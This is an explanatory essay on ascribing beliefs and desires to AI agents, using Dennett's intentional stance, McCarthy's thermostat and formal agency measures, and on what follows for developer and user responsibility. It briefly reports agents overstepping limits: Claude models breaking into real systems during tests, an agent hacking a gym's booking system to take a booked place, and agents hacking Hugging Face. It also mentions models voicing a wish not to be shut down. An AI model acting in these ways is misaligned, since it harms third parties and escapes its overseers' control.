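# Whether AI agents can usefully be described as having beliefs and desires, and what follows for the responsibility of developers and users

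## The argument about ladders and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. People who work with agents often say that an agent wanted to finish a task or believed that a file was missing. Philosophers call this attribution of mental states ascription. A belief, as the term is used here, is a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly. A desire, or goal, represents how things are to be, or ranks outcomes, and directs action towards them. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) uses much the same definitions and traces them to a long tradition in philosophy and computer science.

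When a ladder slips and someone falls, an investigator looks at the rubber feet, the angle and the wet floor. Saying that the ladder wanted to slip would not help explain the fall. With AI agents, however, engineers routinely ask what the system was trying to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. So anyone trying to understand the break-ins will soon ask what the models took their situation to be.

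According to one argument, this difference in how people talk is a sign of a real difference between ladders and AI agents, which affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. The argument has four steps.

1. People have good reason to ascribe a belief or a desire to a thing when doing so helps them to predict or explain what it does.
2. For a ladder, such an ascription adds nothing.
3. For an AI agent it adds something, because the agent's goals can change after deployment and its design no longer tells anyone what it will do.
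4. So people cannot divide responsibility between developer and user as they do for a ladder.

The thought in step 1 is at least as old as *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979). McCarthy distinguished whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful, two questions that step 1 merges. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. McCarthy ascribed beliefs even to thermostats, but thought the practice most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely. It can help even someone who has a program's complete code, because the program's state at a given moment is usually hidden and a full simulation of the program and its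 surroundings might run a billion times too slowly.

McCarthy also thought that ascribing beliefs to a machine could help people repair it. Suppose an agent searches the wrong folder, reports that a file does not exist, and takes every later step as though that were true. Saying that it believed the file was missing summarizes this behavior, and an engineer who starts from that false belief needs to read only the part of the record that shows how it arose.

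The intentional stance does not make a ladder easier to predict. This stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* notes that one can adopt it towards a hammer, but that doing so yields no new information. The design stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour from what it was built to do, is already enough. Ladders do change after they are sold, as rungs rot and feet wear smooth, but this wear does not give them different aims. Change alone therefore cannot be what separates a ladder from an agent.

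A lot of software falls between a ladder and an AI agent. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* treats "tool" and "agent" as prototypes, so the same language model can be a good example of a tool in one conversation and of an agent in another. The ladder is useful to the argument because it is an extreme case of a tool.

### How an AI agent is made and used

Steps 3 and 4 depend on how these systems work. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The developer, the company that trains the model or builds the agent, makes the model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. A further round of training, called reinforcement learning, rewards the outputs that people prefer. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that this second round arguably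 makes models more coherently goal-directed, but cautions that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. The developer chooses the reward but has to find out afterwards what the training produced.

Models typically learn during training and not after deployment, as HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* explains, though that may be changing as developers give them more memory. This limits what step 3 can mean. If the weights stay fixed, an agent's goals can change during use only because of what the model receives: its instructions, its stored notes, and whatever its tools return.

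The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The company that runs the agent first supplies standing instructions, and the user adds a task. The model takes this text and produces more, some of which names an action, such as opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model then processes again. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or someone stops it. In most products, the agent's memory is notes that the software saves and adds to the text in a later session. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on a schedule, keeps its memory between sessions, and sends messages on its user's behalf over WhatsApp, Slack and Discord.

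What a user leaves out of an instruction matters as much as what it includes. Trent (2026) points out in *Don't Blame the Bot* that people used to give software both a goal and a method. Someone who wanted a payroll file specified the query, validation rules, output format and destination, and the program followed those instructions. People give an agent a goal, such as "Resolve this ticket," but often leave the method open.

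Besides the developer, there is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent into service, and the user, the person or organisation that gives it tasks. An airline that buys a model and builds a customer-service agent on it is a deployer, and its passengers are users; a programmer who installs an agent on a home computer is both. The agent itself may be made of separate parts. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a coordinating "wrapper" around a language model from one provider and tools that run as independent services. A ladder generally has one maker and one user at a time, but an agent may have been designed by several parties, none of whom saw the whole design.

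### Does the conclusion follow?

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a case from Australia that shows the difficulty. A user told an AI agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took a place from someone who had already booked.

Roughly, the maker of a ladder is responsible for defects and the user for careless use, though product liability law is more exact. That division makes sense because the maker chose the design and the user controls where the ladder stands. In the fitness case, the developer had never heard of the gym, and the user asked for a place, not a break-in. If neither meets the ordinary conditions of responsibility, the harm falls into what philosophers and lawyers call a responsibility gap.

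Yet the case fits step 3 badly because, judging by the report, the agent's goal never changed. The user wanted a place in the class, and the agent got one, though by surprising means.

Some critics think the same is true of AI agents generally. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane accepts that agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but argues that the goals ultimately driving them come from the humans who program and instruct them. A footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender is meaningless without the larger aim of scoring. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), Shea agrees that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but says that these are for now imposed from outside, whereas living things have their own. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) goes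 further, arguing that AI systems' behaviour results mainly from design decisions and that calling them independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that program, buy and deploy them.

Mentioning a goal can be useful wherever the goal came from. An onlooker who knows a courier's destination can predict the courier's turns, even though the sender chose the destination. So these objections do not undermine step 1. They do show that step 3 contains two claims, that an agent's goals can change and that its design does not reveal what it will do. The second can be true without the first, and an older version of the argument used only the second. Gless, Silverman and Weigend wrote that neither the producers and programmers nor the users of self-driving cars and other robots can foresee all of a machine's possible actions, since its instructions are to learn from experience and try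 out new strategies.

The difference affects how much responsibility the user bears. If the agent merely found a surprising route to what the user asked for, the user still set the aim, and the unpredictability resembles that of a horse or a new chemical, for which people have long had to assign responsibility. If what the agent was pursuing had changed, for example because its stored notes had come to steer it towards some other outcome, "I asked for something else" becomes a much better defence. The ladder argument is distinctive only to the extent that what agents pursue really does change in this way.

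Even then, step 4 needs an unstated premise, that people answer only for what they could foresee or control. Not everyone accepts it. The legal scholar Herbosch accepts in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI produces outcomes its developers or deployers cannot fully anticipate. But in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he maintains that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume, and that existing law can handle them. Trent argues in non-legal terms that if a system you deployed took an action, a human created the conditions for it. Someone who takes that view can accept steps 1 to 3 and still hold the deployer responsible.

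### Useful, true, responsible

Step 1 supports only the claim that it is useful to describe an AI agent as having beliefs and desires. It does not support the claims that the description is true or that the agent is responsible for what it does. These three claims are easy to confuse, and much of the public disagreement comes from people hearing one and answering another.

Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that describing agents in human terms is useful. The example is an incident in which agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents can be described as having decided to work together towards their goals, or as algorithms that training had conditioned to take certain actions. Goedecke finds both accounts consistent with the facts, but thinks only the human-like one readily explains why a hierarchy of planners and executors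 emerged and why some agents argued or refused to cooperate. This is weaker support than a correct prediction would have been, because explaining an event afterwards is easier than predicting it. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects that industry rhetoric treats whatever models do as intentional. That worry is about how the vocabulary influences policy, and it could be justified even if the vocabulary helps people predict what agents do.

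Two sources disagree about whether the usefulness of ascribing beliefs and goals to a system is evidence that it has them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a pragmatic strategy with no metaphysical implication, and warns against taking a system's sophisticated behaviour as evidence that it has intentional states. List thinks usefulness is evidence of such states but is not what having them consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. On this view, if people can explain a system well only by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, that is a reason to think it has them.

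The two positions are closer than they look. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* addresses the ELIZA effect, users' tendency to credit a program with understanding because of superficial verbal cues. That tendency is poor evidence of anything in the machine. List relies on better evidence, which is sustained success in explaining and predicting a system's behavior. Ward avoids the dispute by calling systems agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals.

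Responsibility is a separate question from whether these descriptions are useful or true. If a dog knocks over a stranger to get a sandwich, it is useful to say that the dog wanted the sandwich, and most people would call that true, but the owner apologises. Goedecke finds it useful to say that Amazon "wants" something but denies that companies have thoughts or goals. Courts nevertheless hold companies liable every day. Sartor (2009) argued that the cognitive states people ascribe to software agents matter in contract and tort law even though the agents have no rights or duties of their own. People who ask when a machine itself could be responsible require more than beliefs and desires. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* looks for a capacity to hold normative commitments, which a system would show by continuing to perform as well as its constraints allow when those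 constraints change.

None of the three claims requires consciousness. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the liability of AI agents, uses "want" in a purely behaviourist sense, without suggesting that the system feels anything when something thwarts its goal. The claim about truth is more open to dispute, because some philosophers hold that belief and desire partly consist of dispositions to conscious experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions whether they have good grounds for this view, and finds that agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of other accounts. Responsibility does not require consciousness either, since courts order companies to pay damages without first asking whether the companies feel anything.

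## When a belief-and-desire description is useful

Step 1 of the ladder argument comes with a method, which Dennett introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971) by asking how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, following the electricity through the circuits. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use this stance when something is broken or unplugged. A player who takes the design stance ignores the materials and relies on what each part is for. Someone who has the program can carry out its instructions on paper and arrive at the same move, provided the machine is working properly. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) adds the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the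 dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

By 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent could predict a computer's move better by taking the intentional stance, which meant working out the most rational move given the rules, the goal of checkmate and what the machine could know about the position. This approach assumes that the machine is working as designed and that the design is good, so a prediction can fail because the machine breaks down or because the program plays badly.

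### The procedure

*True Believers* breaks the strategy into steps. The person making the prediction first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. They then work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, they predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest train ticket to Vienna that arrives before noon. The agent opens a timetable with three trains: one for 19 euros that arrives at 2 p.m., one for 29 euros at 11 a.m., and one for 45 euros at 10 a.m. The agent ought to believe what the timetable shows and ought to want what the user asked for, so it will buy the 29-euro ticket. We can predict this without knowing anything about the model's weights, and seeing them would help little.

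Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. For an AI agent, that experience is mostly the text it has received. A false belief needs a special history, usually made up mainly of true beliefs, as when someone believes a falsehood because a normally reliable friend said it. In the security tests that Anthropic reviewed, an observer following the rule would have expected the Claude models to trust their instructions and treat their targets as simulated, at least until the models found evidence to the contrary.

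A person's list of desires starts with things like survival, food and comfort, and grows to include whatever the person believes to be a means to them. An agent's list can start with its instructions. Putting a desire into words often makes it more exact. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and hears the reply "How many?" The user who wrote "before noon" might have been happy to arrive at five past twelve, but the agent can rely only on what the user wrote.

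An observer has to work out an agent's beliefs and desires together, because an action reveals a desire only if the observer knows what the agent believed. An agent that buys the 45-euro ticket may not have seen a cheaper one because the page did not load completely, or it may have given weight to arriving early. Dennett noticed that when a prediction about a person fails, people first revise their view of what the person knew or how the person ranks goals, before doubting the person's rationality. With enough revisions, anyone can make almost any behaviour look rational, so a revision is of little use unless it also helps with the next prediction.

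The intentional stance rarely predicts a single act. A typical chess position has many legal moves, and the stance narrows them to the perhaps half a dozen worth considering. It cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy today, but it may give good reason to think that the trader will not buy utilities.

### The lectern and the ladder

The method as described so far can be applied even to furniture. Dennett tried it on the lectern in a lecture room. He supposed that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as the lectern does. This prediction is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and Dennett had chosen its belief and desire to fit that outcome.

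A ladder is a slightly harder case, because ladders sometimes do move. We can predict from elementary mechanics that a ladder with nobody on it, leaning against a smooth wall, will stay up as long as the tangent of its angle to the floor is at least 1/(2μ), where μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well its feet grip. If μ is 0.5, the ladder holds at 45 degrees or more. If water on the floor lowers μ to 0.2, it needs an angle of at least about 68 degrees.

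The intentional stance doesn't help predict whether a leaning ladder will fall. Deciding whether the ladder ought to want to stay up or lie down would require knowing the friction and the angle, and anyone who knows those can already predict whether it will fall.

Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to think a system is well designed and predicting it from the design or physical stance is impractical. A good ladder meets only the first condition, while a chess computer meets both. Dennett remarked that the computer's opponent can always refuse to adopt the intentional stance, but will then lose.

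Describing an AI agent as having beliefs and desires can be as uninformative as describing the lectern that way. If someone watches an agent take a place in a fitness class and concludes that it wanted the place, they have not yet used the description to predict anything. In the train example, by contrast, the observer knew the goal from the instruction and the beliefs from the timetable before the agent acted. To find out whether the vocabulary helps with a particular agent, people should write down its supposed beliefs and goals before running it.

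### McCarthy's conditions

McCarthy asked what makes one ascription of beliefs to a particular machine better than another. In McCarthy's notation, B(s, p) means that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s, so choosing B means deciding which beliefs go with which states. McCarthy thought it impossible to define B for every machine in every environment, but people can set criteria for criticising any proposed B. McCarthy called this a second-order definition because the criteria apply to a whole set of ascriptions at once.

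By these criteria, a machine's beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences, be as consistent as possible, and change reasonably in response to new observations and messages. The machine should do, more or less, what it believes will achieve its goals. It should believe what it asserts, unless one of its goals involves lying. A smaller set of beliefs is better if it accounts for the same behaviour. This preference rules out ascribing beliefs to stones, which neither change nor do anything, and would rule out ascribing them to the lectern. If several good ascriptions disagree, McCarthy counts only the beliefs common to all of them as the machine's.

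McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. The ascription is legitimate because the beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to suitable action. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs it to understand thermostats and that the example was partly a provocation. It is still modestly useful because the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in many different ways.

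McCarthy met a more practical case in his own house, where it was too hot upstairs. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Describing the thermostats this way supplied hypotheses to check, but both were wrong. A stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water.

The benefit was greater with the large computers that many users shared in the 1970s. If such a system would not run a program, the user could guess that it believed the program had just run, or that the user's quota was exhausted. People could often test these guesses while knowing little about the system's code. But complexity alone does not make such descriptions useful. McCarthy noted that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them.

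McCarthy thought Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental states to machines were very similar to his own, but that Dennett had credited the chess programs with too much. The programs' beliefs almost always concerned particular positions. No program of the time could represent a general judgement about a position, such as that White might cramp Black by putting pressure on a weak pawn, and McCarthy thought this explained many of their weaknesses. He also distinguished between believing the laws of logic and merely using them. Similarly, an AI agent that acts sensibly in one situation does not necessarily hold the general belief a person would need in order to act that way.

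McCarthy and Dennett also differ on what an ascription describes. McCarthy wanted to define mental qualities through a machine's states. He distrusted definitions that mention only behaviour, since a person may think someone thick-headed but be too polite to show it. In 1971 Dennett declined to say that chess computers really have beliefs, because calling their states beliefs or "belief-analogues" makes no difference to the prediction. He went further in *True Believers*, holding that being reliably predictable from ascribed beliefs and desires is all there is to being a believer. Step 1 of the ladder argument needs only his earlier, weaker claim.

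### Do too many things pass the test?

Dennett gave examples in which even lightning and apple trees are described as having beliefs and desires. An electrician once explained that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and advised protecting a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. In another example, apple trees in places with late spring storms had better be cautious about concluding that it is spring. If lightning and apple trees can be described this way, it may seem to mean very little that AI agents can be too.

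Dennett answered that the cases differ enormously in degree, but that there is no exact point at which a thermostat becomes a believer and looking for one would be endless work. A simple thermostat has so few connections to the world that the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could let it see people shivering, teach it that Winnipeg is cold in December, and have it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more they add, the harder it becomes to use the device for anything except heating rooms, and the more definite its beliefs about heat become.

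McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers zero and one. People who only had to think about thermostats would not bother with the concept of belief, just as people who only had to think about zero and one would not bother with the concept of number. McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) also argues that ascribing human characteristics to a machine is a good idea when it says something that people cannot say as conveniently in another way. It still considers it silly to shout "This terminal hates me!" and hit the terminal. One of its acceptable examples is an electric blanket's instructions, which warn that a control left on a cold window sill will "think" the whole room is cold and overheat the bed. The word probably helped some people understand the warning, though most could manage without it.

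As with the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires proves little. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recalls the Heider-Simmel film, in which viewers saw the movements of triangles and circles as pursuit, conflict and escape. But we can check whether attributing beliefs and desires improves prediction, as it does for the chess computer and not for the lectern. That test still distinguishes an AI agent from a ladder, so the ladder argument survives this objection.

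### Does the usefulness depend on the observer's ignorance?

Someone playing chess against a program needs the intentional stance because they cannot work through the program, though an engineer with unlimited time could do without it. McCarthy seems to accept this, since all his reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program whose code is known concern limits on what people can find out and calculate. If these limits were the only reason to describe an AI agent as having beliefs and desires, the description might be right for the agent's user and wrong for its developer. It would then be odd to base a division of responsibility on it.

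Dennett developed the reply from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the thought experiment, Martians can predict everything on Earth from the motions of particles, without treating any human as an agent. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But they do not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had nearly the same effect on the market. Similarly, when a woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine, any human eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how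 well it works is an objective fact.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, put this in terms of data compression. In his example, a program draws six pictures of the same black and white bars with different amounts of noise. When there is little noise, someone can transmit a picture briefly by saying "bars" and listing the few wrong dots, but when noise hides the bars, they have to send every dot. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Beliefs and desires are real in that sense if describing people or machines in those terms compresses what they do, allowing for some errors. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how much realism this amounts to, and proposes a stricter criterion based on the length of the program that would carry out the interpretation.

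Dennett's other example in the paper is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their eight neighbours. Certain groups of cells, called gliders, keep their form and drift across the grid. Someone who thinks in gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell. In 1979, McCarthy had used the same game to imagine robots made entirely of such cells. They could know the complete physics of their world and its exact starting state, but their simulations would always run more slowly than the world. McCarthy expected that, to compete or cooperate, they would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to one another. So even complete knowledge of a system does not always remove the need for the intentional stance.

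A belief-and-desire description of an AI agent is therefore not redundant, even for a developer who can inspect every weight. Two agents built on models that share no weights might both buy the 29-euro ticket, and a full record of either computation would leave out what the agents have in common. Developers can also take other stances, though, which most users cannot. Dennett made this point about the chess computer, where an opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the machine takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance.

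Equally good rival descriptions would be a further reason for doubt. Dennett allowed that two interpretations of a person might sometimes do equally well, with no fact to decide between them. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) said he thought such cases were rare and that philosophers made too much of them. He compared interpreting a robot to solving a secret message. A short message may have two sensible solutions, but a long one almost never does, and a reasonably elaborate robot should likewise admit only one interpretation. Dennett had used the same comparison in *True Believers*, so the two differ mostly in emphasis. An agent with a long record of varied actions should therefore be easier to interpret than one that has answered a single question.

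### Searle and Block on the inside of the machine

The philosopher John Searle thought that this way of talking confused useful metaphor with fact. In his account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named three about the temperature of the room. Searle admired the courage of the answer but counted it among the exaggerated claims people make for computers. He thought a thermostat or a computer only behaves as if it had beliefs, because nothing in it means anything to the machine.

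Searle's main argument is the Chinese room. In the version that *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* describes, a person who knows no Chinese memorises rules for rearranging Chinese characters. The resulting answers read like those of an intelligent Chinese speaker, yet the person understands none of the conversation. Searle inferred that a computer, which also only follows rules, understands nothing. McCarthy replied that Searle had failed to separate the hardware from the process, because the person acts as the hardware while the set of rules understands Chinese. That reply will not persuade anyone who finds it absurd for a set of rules to understand something. Dennett would look instead at how the symbols connect to the world, as with the thermostat that has eyes and buys fuel.

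Step 1 is only the claim that a belief-and-desire description is useful, so it can be true even if Searle is right. Searle's objection counts against the move from "it helps to say that the agent wanted this" to "the agent wanted this, so the blame lies with the agent".

The philosopher Ned Block's objection, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), concerns a machine whose builders have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could talk as well as a person for an hour, but all the intelligence in the conversation would be its programmers'. If belief were only predictable behaviour, the machine would have beliefs, which Block thought plainly wrong.

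Nobody could build the list machine. If there were only ten sensible replies at each of a hundred turns, the list would contain 10^100 conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Dennett pointed out that, for intelligent systems in general, a small increase in what a system has to handle tends to multiply its internal complexity. A brain of limited size must therefore rely on compact principles for representing the world, and the same should hold for any machine that performs as well. Block could answer that an impossible machine is still a good counterexample to a definition of belief, but it is a weak objection to using the intentional stance on machines that people can build. Even the list machine would be easy to predict from the intentional stance.

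### Hammers, language models and two meanings of "want"

In *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, Eleni Angelou applies Dennett's stances to large language models. Describing a hammer as having beliefs and desires does not help predict what it will do, as with Dennett's lectern, and the same is true of most ordinary software. Angelou gives two reasons why the design stance is not enough for a language model. Its outputs are in practice hard to tell from a person's, and its developers train it to find a procedure for solving a problem rather than writing one themselves. For Angelou, a model's "beliefs" are what it has absorbed from its training text, and its "goal" depends on the task it has been given. Angelou's example of a "desire" is the wish not to be shut down, which models express under some prompts.

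The second reason is stronger. Seeming human was never part of Dennett's test, which the chess computer passed by typing out moves. But if developers do not know what procedure their training has produced, they cannot follow it step by step as a programmer could follow a chess program, and the intentional stance may be the only practical way to predict what the model will do. The post is from 2024, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, and deals mainly with conversation. An AI agent is a better test, because its actions can show that a prediction is wrong. A wish that a model expresses when prompted is weaker evidence. Ascribing that wish to the model is useful only if it helps predict something else, such as what the model does when someone tries to shut it down.

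One reader, commenting on the post, objected that "want" does not mean the same for a thermostat as for a person. Nobody who says that a thermostat wants the room to be warm expects it to make long-term plans. The intentional stance towards thermostats is therefore different from the one towards people and comes with different predictions. Somebody who adopts an intentional stance towards a language model learns less than it seems, because most of the predictions still have to come from experience with language models.

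Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, notes that people say AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, wanted to win. This description was useful because Lee could predict the program's moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do. But Bridewell argues that AI researchers' technical versions of belief and intention capture much less than the everyday ideas. For example, people who know a colleague's plan can guess which objects and events will matter to that colleague, but knowing the formally defined "intentions" of some programs doesn't allow such a guess.

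Another commenter pointed to "shocking gaps" in language models' understanding, such as confidently stated inventions, where predictions from the intentional stance fail. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise notes that accuracy can fall during long conversations, a worry for agents that work over many steps. Dennett never required perfection, and people also forget things and contradict themselves. But people know from long experience where other people tend to lapse, and they still have to learn this about a new AI agent.

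The fitness-class case shows how a borrowed meaning can mislead. Dennett's predictions about the chess computer depend on its constraints as well as its goals and information, and in chess the rules supply the constraints. A person who wants a place in a class normally also wants to get it without breaking into the gym's computers. Anyone who says that an agent "wants" the place may assume without noticing that it has this second desire too, although neither the instruction nor the agent's past behaviour gives any reason to think so.

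## Formal measures that separate agents from tools

If someone writes down an AI agent's supposed goal before running it, they can check afterwards how well that goal predicted what the agent did. Several groups of researchers have developed mathematical versions of this check. Most of their measures distinguish an AI agent from a ladder, but they give different results for thermostats and, more surprisingly, for AI systems whose weights no longer change.

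### Two explanations compared by Bayes' rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes an observer who watches a system's inputs and outputs and can explain them in two ways. One is to treat the system as a device and look for a rule linking outputs to inputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". The other is to treat it as an agent, suppose it has a goal, and work out which actions would best achieve that goal. These are versions of Dennett's physical and intentional stances, and the paper leaves out his design stance.

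The observer does not bet on a single rule or goal, but holds a whole family of device models and a whole family of goal models. Within each family, the models that predict the behaviour well gain weight as the evidence comes in. If the observer begins by thinking the two families equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = G(y | x) / (G(y | x) + D(y | x))

Here x is the sequence of inputs the system has received and y is the sequence of outputs it has produced. G(y | x) is the probability of those outputs under the goal models, averaged by weight, and D(y | x) is the same for the device models. P(agent | x, y) is the resulting probability that the system is an agent. An observer who starts from unequal probabilities can instead multiply the starting odds that the system is an agent by G(y | x) / D(y | x).

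The evidence can build up quickly. Suppose someone blocks a delivery robot's path to a loading bay ten times, and each time the robot finds a new route to the bay. If the goal model gave each new route a probability of 0.9 and the device model gave it 0.5, each new route multiplies the odds that the robot is an agent by 1.8. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1.8^10, or about 357, so an observer who started from even odds would now be 99.7 per cent sure that the robot is an agent.

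For a ladder, both models predict "stays put" with near certainty. The ratio is 1, so the odds stay at their starting value however long the observer watches. In one version of the method, each description has a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. If it takes ten more bits to describe the ladder as wanting to stay put than to say that it stays put, the odds start at 1 to 1,024 and remain there. With the same starting odds, the probability for the description of the robot as wanting something would reach only 26 per cent after ten blockages but would pass 50 per cent after twelve. The starting odds matter less as the record of varied behaviour grows.

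Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device models treated each move as a response to the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. Their goal models assumed the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device models by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the goal models by about 900 to one. They also favoured the goal models when the triangle took 66 steps to make a 36-step journey, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. The method gave random movement a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, though neither family of models predicted it well.

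In one trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and later turned towards another. Goal models that allowed only one fixed goal did worse than the device models. When the observer allowed for a change of goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the goal models did overwhelmingly better than the device models. So a system can change its goals and still be worth describing as an agent, as long as the changes are rare, because a goal that changed at every step would predict nothing. Step 3 of the ladder argument gives goal change as a reason why ascribing goals to an AI agent is useful, but in this trial the ascription was useful because each goal lasted for a while.

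The same paper discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path, which Newton's laws predict more easily. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, is the opposite case because a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

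The results also depend on which goals and device models the observer considers. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals tested. If the device models include every possible program, they also include every program that works out the best action for a given goal, so the goal models can never outperform them by more than a fixed margin. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by penalising programs that take a long time to run.

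### What would the system have done otherwise?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does exactly what it would do if it wanted to stop the water. They also point out that no goal could describe a single yes-or-no choice more briefly than stating the choice itself.

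"Discovering Agents" instead defines an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time, heading left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts heading left meets the criterion.

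The experimenter can also find out whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes the right-hand square. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, a mouse that likes the right-hand square still has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, but a mouse that wants only cheese does not.

A ladder fails this test because the consequences of slipping do not affect how it behaves. A wet floor makes it slip, but it would slip in the same way whether or not that hurt someone.

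The thermostat is harder to classify. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by this criterion. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat, together with the process that created it, as an agent. A ladder together with its manufacturer would count as an agent for the same reason, since a manufacturer who learned that customers' floors were slippery could fit better feet.

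They reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not, because it is frozen. This conflicts with *Agents and Devices*, which treats AlphaGo, a frozen network, as a clear candidate for the intentional stance. An observer can predict AlphaGo's moves by assuming that it aims to win, but if someone reversed the rules without retraining the network, it would keep playing to win by the old ones.

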